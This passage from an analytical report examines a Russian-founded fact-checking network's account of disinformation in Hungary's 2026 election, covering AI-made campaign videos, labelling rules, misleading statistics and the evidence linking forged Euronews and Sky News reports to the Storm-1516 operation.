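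The network did explain why it believed the clip was synthetic. Demény and colleagues describe the six videos as AI-made without saying how they knew, and Lakmusz's digests don't give a test either. None of these accounts gives a detector score for the series. The identification is still probably correct, because Hungarian researchers who had followed the campaign for months reached the same conclusion as analysts in Moscow who had good reason to disagree with them. Ellenszél could settle the question by naming the speakers or releasing the original recordings.

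The network's Ellenszél example also has a clear source, because Ellenszél published the series on its own page. Some AI videos supporting opposition candidates were harder to attribute. In *Circumventing Meta's ban with AI-generated campaign videos*, Lakmusz described an obscure Facebook page whose AI videos supported a Democratic Coalition candidate and discredited his Tisza rival. The candidate said he had nothing to do with them. The page's advertisements targeted the same five towns as the anonymous war videos that helped Justice Minister Bence Tuzson, and another unexplained page advertised an AI video for a candidate of the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party in the same constituency. Anyone who cited those videos as evidence of opposition manipulation might have been blaming the victims of a trick.

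### Whether Ellenszél had to label the videos

Demény and colleagues do not say whether the series carried AI labels, and neither does Lakmusz in its digests, so the complaint that the clip had none relies on the network's account.

Hungarian law did not require private individuals, organisations or media service providers to label AI content, although media service providers had to give accurate information. According to Demény and colleagues, the law treats AI as a tool, so the legal question is whether the person using it has broken an ordinary rule, such as the ban on defamation. The criminal ban on false recordings that damage a reputation was of little use here, because an invented speaker has no reputation to damage.

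The labelling duty in the EU's AI Act did not yet apply, and applying it to this case would not have been simple. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A lawyer for Ellenszél could argue that invented people do not resemble existing ones. An opponent could argue that the videos imitated a real kind of event, an interview with voters. Ellenszél might also have called the series satire. The Act still requires disclosure for satire, but allows it in a form that does not spoil the work.

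The European Commission was also preparing a voluntary code with more detailed guidance on labels. It published the second draft on 5 March, a month after the videos appeared. The draft covered services that create AI content but not the platforms that distribute it.

That left the platforms' own rules, which differed:

| Platform | Rule on AI content, according to Demény and colleagues |
|---|---|
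| Facebook and Instagram | Meta adds a label if it detects standard technical markers or the uploader discloses the use of AI |
| TikTok | Creators must label AI content; TikTok bans some misleading AI content altogether |
| YouTube | Creators must declare AI content when they upload it; YouTube may remove videos that misrepresent a candidate even if they carry a label |

Ellenszél posted on Facebook, where Meta had said in 2024 that it would label deepfakes rather than remove them. This approach fails if a file has lost its technical markers and the uploader doesn't disclose that it was made with AI.

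The lack of rules also let the governing party, Fidesz, decide when to disclose its use of AI. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) described the legal position as a grey area and reported that Fidesz had labelled some of its AI advertisements but not others.

People on both sides had asked for stricter rules. In the summer of 2025 the government's commissioner for AI, László Palkovics, said he wanted a code of ethics and a bill restricting political uses of AI before the election, according to Telex's *Fidesz and AI* (2025). He saw it as an ethical question whether a party chose to manipulate voters this way, since both sides had the means. No such restriction was in force when the campaign began. Lakmusz pointed out that the Democratic Coalition also opposed AI-generated political content and wanted to regulate it during campaigns, when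 it asked whether the party would do anything about the videos that were helping it.

The network's complaint is therefore fair as a criticism of Ellenszél's ethics. Demény and colleagues, who had no sympathy for the network's sponsors, also recommended that political actors always label AI content, however little of a video it affects and whatever its purpose. But to be consistent, the network would have had to apply that standard to Fidesz as well, and TASS does not quote it criticising any unlabelled content from the governing side.

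### What the network could have cited on statistics

The network could have illustrated its point about distorted statistics with several claims that Lakmusz had already checked, some from each side:

| Claim | Who made it | Lakmusz's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The prices of some products rose 15- to 24-fold between 2010 and 2025 | Tisza's programme | A false presentation of price statistics |
| Emigration was worse from Hungary than from Poland | István Kapitány, Tisza | Misleading data; relative to population, more Hungarians than Poles had returned home |
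| Twice as many dual citizens abroad had registered as voted last time | Klára Dobrev, leader of the Democratic Coalition | Misleading; an exaggerated account of a slight increase |
| Family policy led to 200,000 more births | Viktor Orbán | Highly misleading |
| The government created one million new jobs | Viktor Orbán | Inaccurate, although the employment rate had risen |
| An 11% increase in the minimum wage was a unique achievement | Viktor Orbán | At least three European countries had larger increases |

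Tisza should have doubted the price figures in its programme, because a 15-fold rise over 15 years requires prices to grow by about 20% every year, and a 24-fold rise requires about 24%. The mistake may have been honest. Lakmusz called it an "error" in its first weekly digest, and the headline of its article on the subject suggests that data from Hungary's statistical office had misled the party. The figures were wrong in either case, but anyone who accuses Tisza of deliberate distortion has to show that the party knew they were wrong.

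Dobrev's claim is misleading in a less obvious way, because it compares registrations for one election with votes in the previous one. Suppose that 100 people register for an election and 55 of them vote. If 110 people register for the next election, that is twice the number who voted in the first, although registrations have grown by only 10%. A fair comparison would use registrations for both elections, and Lakmusz found only a small increase between them.

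This would have been an especially good example for the network because the Democratic Coalition used the inflated figure in the same campaign against voting rights that Ellenszél's videos supported. One case would have covered both AI content and distorted statistics.

Orbán's figure for births has a different weakness. The 200,000 children are the difference between the number born and the number who would have been born without the government's policies, which nobody can observe. Such estimates can be legitimate if whoever makes them explains the assumptions, but different assumptions can give very different totals. The claim about jobs presents a higher employment rate as a count of new jobs. The rate is the share of working-age people who have jobs, so it can rise without any new jobs if the working-age population shrinks.

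These claims are ordinary political exaggerations that did not need AI, and they show that the network was right to include misleading statistics among the campaign's problems. Tisza's figures on prices and Orbán's on births would together have supported the network's conclusion that manipulation came from across the political spectrum.

Throughout the campaign, Lakmusz also checked politicians' own statements, as the network later urged fact-checkers to do. In its February digest, Lakmusz checked long speeches Orbán and Magyar had given on the same weekend and found errors in both. Magyar had claimed that Fidesz politicians were the ones who wanted to bring back conscription, probably based on a remark Orbán made 25 years earlier, before Hungary abolished it. He had also said that starving Filipino guest workers had eaten ducks and goldfish from the zoo, and later said this had happened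 at a lake in a nearby park. The people who maintain the lake told Lakmusz that they had noticed no missing animals and had never stocked it with goldfish.

### Who published first

The network's text refers to the election as over, so the analysts cannot have finished it before 12 April. Lead Stories and Euronews had exposed the Euronews forgery about three weeks earlier. Payne's check of the Sky News forgery appeared in the last days of the campaign. Lakmusz's first report on Ellenszél came out roughly eight weeks before TASS's article, and Lakmusz articles from January and February also covered most of the statistical claims.

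This order of publication does not prove that the network copied anyone. Two people investigating the same forgery should find the same rally recording and the same registration date. For example, Malashenko's check and the Euronews report came out on the same day and overlap considerably. Neither refers to the other, and nobody would take the overlap as a sign of copying.

A shared mistake, or an unusual detail that the network could have found only in someone else's work, would be better evidence of copying. The passages that TASS quotes contain neither. The word "nagyapai" and the clip about churches suggest that the analysts did at least some of their own research. So does the absence of Malashenko's detector scores, which someone copying from Malashenko would have had good reason to include in an article about AI.

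The Sky News example is harder to judge. The network's description adds almost nothing to Payne's two findings, that the pictures were real and the narration was not, and it presents them in the same order. The network may have paraphrased Payne, but there is little else to find in such a simple forgery, so independent work could have produced the same description, and only the analysts' notes could show which happened.

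If the analysts used the earlier checks, they should have credited them, because the network's code requires members to give information about their sources. TASS's article credits no other fact-checker, but an editor at the agency could have removed a reference from the original. Even if the analysts didn't use the earlier checks, a link to Lead Stories or Political Capital would have helped readers see the detector results, the broadcaster's denial and the view counts for themselves.

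## Whether Russian operations were behind the fakes

In the passages that TASS quotes, the GFCN does not say who made the forged Euronews report. The Gnida Project, a group that tracks Russian disinformation using public evidence, attributed it to the operation that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. The operation plants invented stories through fake news sites, videos and paid accounts. Researchers at Clemson University first identified it in December 2023, according to Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* (2025).

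### How researchers attribute a fake

Gnida Project's *Disinformation update* has a short entry on the forgery. It dates the campaign to around 23 March, describes the generated voiceover and the copied website, and lists the story under Storm-1516 without giving the evidence. Readers need to know how researchers usually make such attributions to judge this one.

They compare a new story with earlier ones that they have already tied to an operation. A February smear against Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and critic of Orbán, shows what they look for. Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026) reconstructs it day by day:

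- On 18 February a private individual registered the web address of a supposed investigative news site. Its articles carried dates going back to 2024, which made the site look established.
- On 20 February an X account that mostly spread Fidesz propaganda shared the site's article, which falsely accused Iványi of abusing children. The article cited no sources and read like a poor translation. The post got only a few hundred views.
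- On 21 February, within a few hours, 17 English-language channels from Nigeria posted the article and a matching video. They had tens of thousands of followers.
- A Facebook page that had previously posed as a car repair shop took the site's name and began running two advertisements for the story.

Iványi rejected the accusations and filed a legal complaint, as Lakmusz reported.

The registration date and the false article dates show that somebody planned the smear. The Nigerian channels had no obvious interest in a Hungarian pastor, so somebody probably paid or organised them. But none of this identifies the culprit. The Gnida Project attributed the smear to Storm-1516 because that operation had used the same methods before, an inference that is only as reliable as the earlier attributions.

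### How strong the case is for the Euronews forgery

Several of the same traces appear in the Euronews case. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, found that the counterfeit Euronews site was one of six new sites linked to Storm-1516. *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections* (Paternoster, 2026) reports that all six were registered within two weeks and spread false claims about the Hungarian opposition in English and Hungarian. ISD's short notice, *Russian information operations target Hungarian election* (2026), confirms the finding but does not report a common owner or server, which would be stronger evidence than the registration dates.

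X placed the accounts that spread the video in the United States and Africa, which also fits a Russian operation. *Hungary for more?* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026), a Clemson report published two days before the vote, found that the Hungarian campaign used influencers who were probably paid and a network of commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa. According to Defense One's *Orbán’s loss won’t stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they’re beatable* (2026), the report identified 11 false narratives, and their themes included "offending world leaders", which very probably refers to the Trump story.

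A hired account is weak evidence of Russian involvement on its own, because a marketing account may post for anyone who pays. The evidence is stronger when the same accounts spread many stories from one source. The Clemson researchers found 36 TikTok accounts, with 10,000 to 80,000 followers each, that had never posted Storm-1516 content before January 2026 and then switched from advertising to politics.

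The Gnida Project told Paternoster that most of the operation's Hungarian videos were in a vertical format with unusual dimensions. It thinks Storm-1516 hires contractors who know a region and its language, so each country's material has its own style. A shared format can suggest that the Hungarian videos are related, but it is weak evidence of a link to Moscow.

The best evidence of who is behind a story is something only those people could control. For example, Lakmusz found that one Facebook page had advertised both a story about Magyar planning a coup and another about conscription, and had earlier promoted an AI video of Magyar in dirty trousers. Nobody has published a link of this kind for the Euronews forgery.

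Many news reports repeat the attribution, but not all of them confirm it independently. Euronews, Telex and Lakmusz relied on the Gnida Project. Clemson and ISD did separate work, though either may have started from the project's list of cases. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, also told Desmarais that the story was one of Storm-1516's main articles.

Researchers sometimes disagree about which operation made a fake. The Armenian outlet CivilNet attributed a fake video bearing its logo to Matryoshka, another Russian operation that steals logos, but the Gnida Project rejected that attribution. The group called Storm-1516 only the "likely" source of the dirty-trousers video and of an 11-minute film about Tisza, but did not qualify its attribution of the Euronews forgery.

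Storm-1516 was probably behind the forgery. An imitator could have copied the fake site and the logo, but would also have needed similar distributors and would have had to release the forgery in the same weeks as the operation's other Hungarian stories. The public evidence is still circumstantial, so Malashenko had good reason to say only that the method was characteristic of two Russian-backed campaigns.

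### Who directs Storm-1516

Linking a fake to Storm-1516 does not establish who directs the operation. In an earlier Clemson report, Warren, Linvill and colleagues found it "tightly connected" to the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation that publishes fabricated investigations. They thought coincidence or shared aims could not explain how similarly the two behaved. Telex, citing a Washington Post investigation and US sanctions documents, reports that the operation has close ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The French government's defence and security secretariat, SGDSN, was more cautious, saying in a report heading that a Russian intelligence service "potentially" coordinates the operation.

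Newer evidence points to Vladimir Putin's staff. Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* analyses leaked chats from a server used by a Kremlin-linked consultancy. In them, an unidentified contact and Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, exchange reports on disinformation campaigns about Armenia and Zelensky. Gnida Project had earlier attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516. It concluded that Storm-1516 at least coordinates with Zakharova, while the GRU's exact role remains unclear.

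The leaked reports concern other countries, and the attribution still depends on the group's earlier work. But if the documents are genuine, they are better evidence of state involvement than any similarity between websites, because they show an official discussing the results.

### The Sky News forgery

Lead Stories did not attribute the false report of Magyar's withdrawal to anyone, but the Gnida Project listed it as a Storm-1516 campaign in a later issue of its *Disinformation update* and said the video linked to a counterfeit Sky News site. Paternoster had already discussed the forgery in the article on Storm-1516, which appeared by 10 April.

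This attribution is weaker than the one for the Euronews forgery. It comes from one research group, whose entry gives no evidence beyond a description of the fake. The group also puts the launch at "around April 9", but the X post that Payne examined is from 7 April. The date may be a rough estimate, or the counterfeit site may have appeared after the video. Or Storm-1516 may have built a website around a fake that somebody else had made.

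The two counterfeit addresses resemble each other. One has "us" between the broadcaster's name and "com", and the other has "eu" in the same place. A single author could have made both, but fact-checkers had publicly described the first address two weeks earlier, so anyone could have copied it.

### Other Storm-1516 stories about Hungary

The two forgeries were part of a longer series. Researchers attributed at least the following stories to Storm-1516, all of them false or without evidence. Most of the dates are approximate and come from the Gnida Project:

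| Start (2026) | Story | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January | Magyar used a trip to Ukraine to divert $16.7 million in aid | Video from an invented "European Centre for Investigative Journalism" |
| 20 February | Gábor Iványi abused children | Fake investigative news site |
| 1 March | Magyar stood up in church in dirty trousers after taking drugs | AI video (attribution only "likely") |
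| 19 March | Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi of Tisza helped recruit Hungarians to fight in Ukraine | Fake Hungarian news site |
| 23 March | Magyar insulted Trump | Counterfeit Euronews site |
| 28 March | Tisza's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, was involved in Jeffrey Epstein's trafficking network | Fake news site "24veritas" |
| 2 April | Magyar was planning a coup with the European People's Party in case Tisza lost | The same "24veritas" site |
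| 4 April | Magyar promised to bring back conscription | Copy of Tisza's campaign site |
| 7 April | Magyar's former wife accused him of alcoholism and cruelty in a memoir | Fake Hungarian news site |
| 9 April | Ukraine was preparing to seize a government building in Budapest if Tisza lost | Site possibly connected to a pro-Russian Telegram channel |
| 9 April | Magyar withdrew from the election | Counterfeit Sky News site |

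The use of "24veritas" for two stories links them directly. In *NO Book By Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyar's Ex-Wife Accused Him* (2026), Lead Stories independently found no evidence that the memoir existed and reported that the site behind the story was days old and had an anonymous owner.

The content of a fake doesn't reliably show who made it, because a foreign operation can repeat a local party's message. In the case of the conscription story, Fidesz had been making the same accusation since October, and the Russian version could have helped the party, but Paternoster found no evidence that Fidesz was behind it.

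### Matryoshka's stolen logos

Matryoshka is a network of automated accounts that spreads many short fake videos carrying the logos of well-known organisations. Bot Blocker, a group also known as Antibot4Navalny, named it after the Russian nesting doll because one set of accounts hides another. The group told Lakmusz that the posts usually come from real people's hijacked profiles, which go offline for good after one or two posts (*The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated*).

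Matryoshka's Hungarian material mainly attacked Ukraine. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bots spread disinfo about Ukraine-Hungary tension* describes videos with the logos of Reuters, Euronews, Human Rights Watch, the French broadcaster RFI and an American research institute. In one, Zelensky supposedly insults Orbán's voters in an interview. Another contains a false report of more than a thousand attacks on Hungarians by Ukrainian refugees. Bot Blocker gave The Insider evidence and links to the original posts, but The Insider did not publish the links, to avoid spreading the videos. That was sensible, though it makes the attribution harder for readers to check.

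NewsGuard found five more of the network's false claims within three days in March. One video carried Microsoft's logo and accused Ukrainian hackers of attacking Hungarian banks and airports. Lee also described to Desmarais a fake Le Monde report that accused a Ukrainian artist of poisoning Hungarian dogs.

### Reports of Kremlin plans, and the denials

In March, Panyi (2026) reported in *Putin’s GRU-linked Election Fixers Are Already in Budapest to Help Orbán* that Moscow had sent three people to Hungary on behalf of the GRU. Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff, was reportedly overseeing the operation. Panyi's sources were unnamed security officials from several European countries, and it was unclear whether the team had started work.

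Five days later the Financial Times reported a separate plan by the Social Design Agency, the consultancy whose chats later leaked. The Irish Times republished the report as *Kremlin backs covert campaign to keep Viktor Orban in power* (2026). The agency, which the United States and Britain had sanctioned over the Doppelgänger operation, proposed to supply influential Hungarians with Russian-made memes and videos. It had identified about 50 pro-Orbán and about 30 opposition figures who could spread them. Putin's administration had endorsed the plan, according to people familiar with the matter. The agency warned in its proposal that open Russian support "could have the opposite effect".

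One of Panyi's sources said that Kiriyenko's team was in touch with campaign operatives connected to Orbán's government, while the Financial Times reported that the Social Design Agency had not dealt with the government directly. Both accounts may be true because they concern different groups.

The most extreme proposal was to stage an assassination attempt on Orbán. It came from a unit of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to the Gnida Project's summary of a Washington Post report. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary Votes. Moscow Decides?* quotes the proposal's aim, which was to move the campaign from social and economic questions to emotional ones about security. No attack had taken place when the foundation published its article.

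The plans are evidence of intent, but they do not show who made a particular video. When the Gnida Project reviewed the campaign in the spring, nobody had reported any activity by the Social Design Agency in the Hungarian election. The project later called the agency's plan unsuccessful. None of these reports connects the plans to the Euronews or Sky News forgery.

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, rejected the allegations, telling the Financial Times, "You are most likely making mistaken conclusions based on a fake." Evgeny Stanislavov, the Russian ambassador in Budapest, denied any interference and said Russia only wanted normal relations to continue. The Hungarian government dismissed the report as a "leftwing fake accusation".

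These denials are weak evidence by themselves, because a government would deny a covert operation whether or not it was running one. But readers cannot question unnamed officials or inspect their intelligence either. The case that Storm-1516 made the Euronews forgery does not depend on these sources.

The Orbán camp accused Ukraine in turn. Villamor's *Hungary Report Claims Ukraine Interference in 2026 Vote* presented a Hungarian institute's claim that Ukrainian-linked accounts were trying to influence the campaign. One argument was that the accounts were far more connected to each other than to the wider Hungarian debate. That can be a sign of coordination, but it does not show which country is behind the accounts, and the same limit applies to accusations against Russia.

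### Anonymous TikTok accounts

The question of Russian involvement matters most for a large set of TikTok accounts that attacked Magyar. Lee and Roache (2026), in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán*, identified 34 of them for NewsGuard. These accounts posted hundreds of AI videos, which had about 10 million views. Six of the videos showed an artificial newsreader discussing Magyar's supposed anger problems with invented experts. Others used talking animals or fake versions of the actors Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio.

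The accounts were clearly coordinated, since 22 of the 34 were created within two days in January. TikTok banned them and said they were "part of a covert influence operation that we had previously disrupted". It did not name a country or sponsor, and NewsGuard could not trace the origin.

Either Russia or Fidesz's supporters could have run the accounts, since they had the same motive and AI videos are cheap to make. People might suspect Russia because Magyar had warned on 10 March that Fidesz and Russian services would launch a smear campaign on TikTok, and because NewsGuard had found 50 similar anonymous accounts before Moldova's election. But one of the networks TikTok had already removed was in Hungary and attacked Tisza. If that was the operation TikTok meant, the evidence points to Hungary.

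The same is true of the larger pro-government network on TikTok and Facebook that Lakmusz investigated. Roughly half of the pages in its first search followed both a TikTok channel linked to a pro-government celebrity and a journalist at a pro-government newspaper who had trained at Megafon, the influencer group. Lakmusz said it was hard to tell who ran the accounts. Following someone is only weak evidence of a link, but no one has published even that much evidence of a Russian origin.

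Calling such accounts Russian without evidence could let a Hungarian sponsor escape blame, and would give the Kremlin a real mistake to cite when it denies other accusations. Euronews took more care after the election, when false claims about Magyar's immigration policy spread on X. Paternoster and Thomas (2026), in *Winning Hungary's election hasn't stopped false claims about Péter Magyar*, reported that it was unclear who was behind the claims and that no evidence connected them to pro-Kremlin networks.

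### How many Hungarians the Russian material reached

Russian operations were probably behind few of the fakes, judging by the researchers who followed the election. Szilárd Teczár of Lakmusz told Desmarais that many of the Russian campaigns were in English and on X, which matters much less than Facebook in Hungarian politics. He estimated that at least 90% of the disinformation was domestic.

Storm-1516 also tried to reach Hungarians. According to the Gnida Project, the operation typically promoted English-language sites to a worldwide audience on X and used Facebook ads to bring Hungarians to sites in their own language. Ads for the Iványi story reached nearly 100,000 people, and ads for the Ruszin-Szendi story reached at least 100,000 in a week. Two ads for the conscription story reached more than 20,000 people, most of them aged over 50.

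An audience of 100,000 is slightly more than 1% of Hungary's registered voters. By comparison, the National Resistance Movement's Santa Claus video alone reached at least 1.9 million users. EDMO reported that the first three Storm-1516 stories Lakmusz analysed never reached the mainstream media. The false memoir spread further abroad, where Jarosław Kaczyński, leader of Poland's Law and Justice party, repeated its claims. A party spokesperson later admitted they were false.

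Most of Matryoshka's posts on X showed around 100,000 views, but Bot Blocker told Lakmusz that these counts had probably been inflated, for instance by click farms. Neither Bot Blocker nor Lakmusz found that the videos had reached a mass audience in Hungary.

Some of this material may have been meant for fact-checkers. Suspicious email accounts sent Lakmusz many of the Matryoshka posts. This suggested to its staff that the operation wanted debunks to spread its messages and make it look influential. Debunks and their reach also feature prominently in the leaked reports on Storm-1516's campaigns, though the operation may have tracked them to measure the damage rather than because it welcomed them.

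The campaigns may have been worthwhile for Moscow even if they reached few people. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told Defense One that such campaigns are cheap and have little downside for Russia. Botond Feledy, a foreign policy expert quoted by EDMO, thought they were unlikely to swing many votes on election day but worried about years of division and conspiracy theories. Reach figures from a few weeks cannot confirm or refute his concern because they don't measure such slow effects.

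### Why the GFCN named no one

By 16 April, the attribution of the Euronews forgery had been public for three weeks, and the Clemson and ISD findings were also public. TASS's article does not mention Storm-1516, even to reject the accusation.

Ordinary caution could explain this, since Lead Stories did not say who was behind either forgery. But the GFCN could have reported the Gnida Project's finding and noted any doubts about it.

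Caution about who made the fakes is also hard to reconcile with the GFCN's confident conclusion about the whole political spectrum. If Storm-1516 made both forgeries, they did not come from any Hungarian party. The only remaining support for the conclusion would be Ellenszél, a single opposition outlet that does not represent the whole spectrum.

The GFCN has been less careful elsewhere. It made claims about the Soros family and about a tacit agreement among European institutions on weaker evidence than there is against Storm-1516.

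The founders' interests are a more likely explanation. TASS, a founder and state news agency, would have contradicted the Kremlin's spokesman if it had named a Russian operation. The Gnida Project describes another founder, ANO Dialog, as a propaganda subcontractor of the Presidential Administration, whose official appears in the leaked chats. It also alleges that Lucas Leiroz, who wrote a GFCN training module, helps place the Russian Foundation to Battle Injustice's material on other websites.

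These connections are a conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that the GFCN took part in the Hungarian campaign or that its analysts knew who had made the fakes. The analysts may sincerely have regarded the attribution as Western propaganda, although the GFCN often publishes rebuttals of accusations against Russia and TASS quotes none here. Their willingness to expose the two forgeries counts slightly in their favour, but other fact-checkers had already exposed them, and doing so again did Russia little harm.

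TASS may also have shortened the text. The word "perpetrators" is in a quotation, so it is presumably the analysts' own, but an editor could have removed a sentence about Storm-1516 before or after it. Only the original analysis could rule this out. If it does not name the operation either, the analysts' drafts or correspondence might show whether they left the name out because they doubted the evidence or because of who founded the GFCN.
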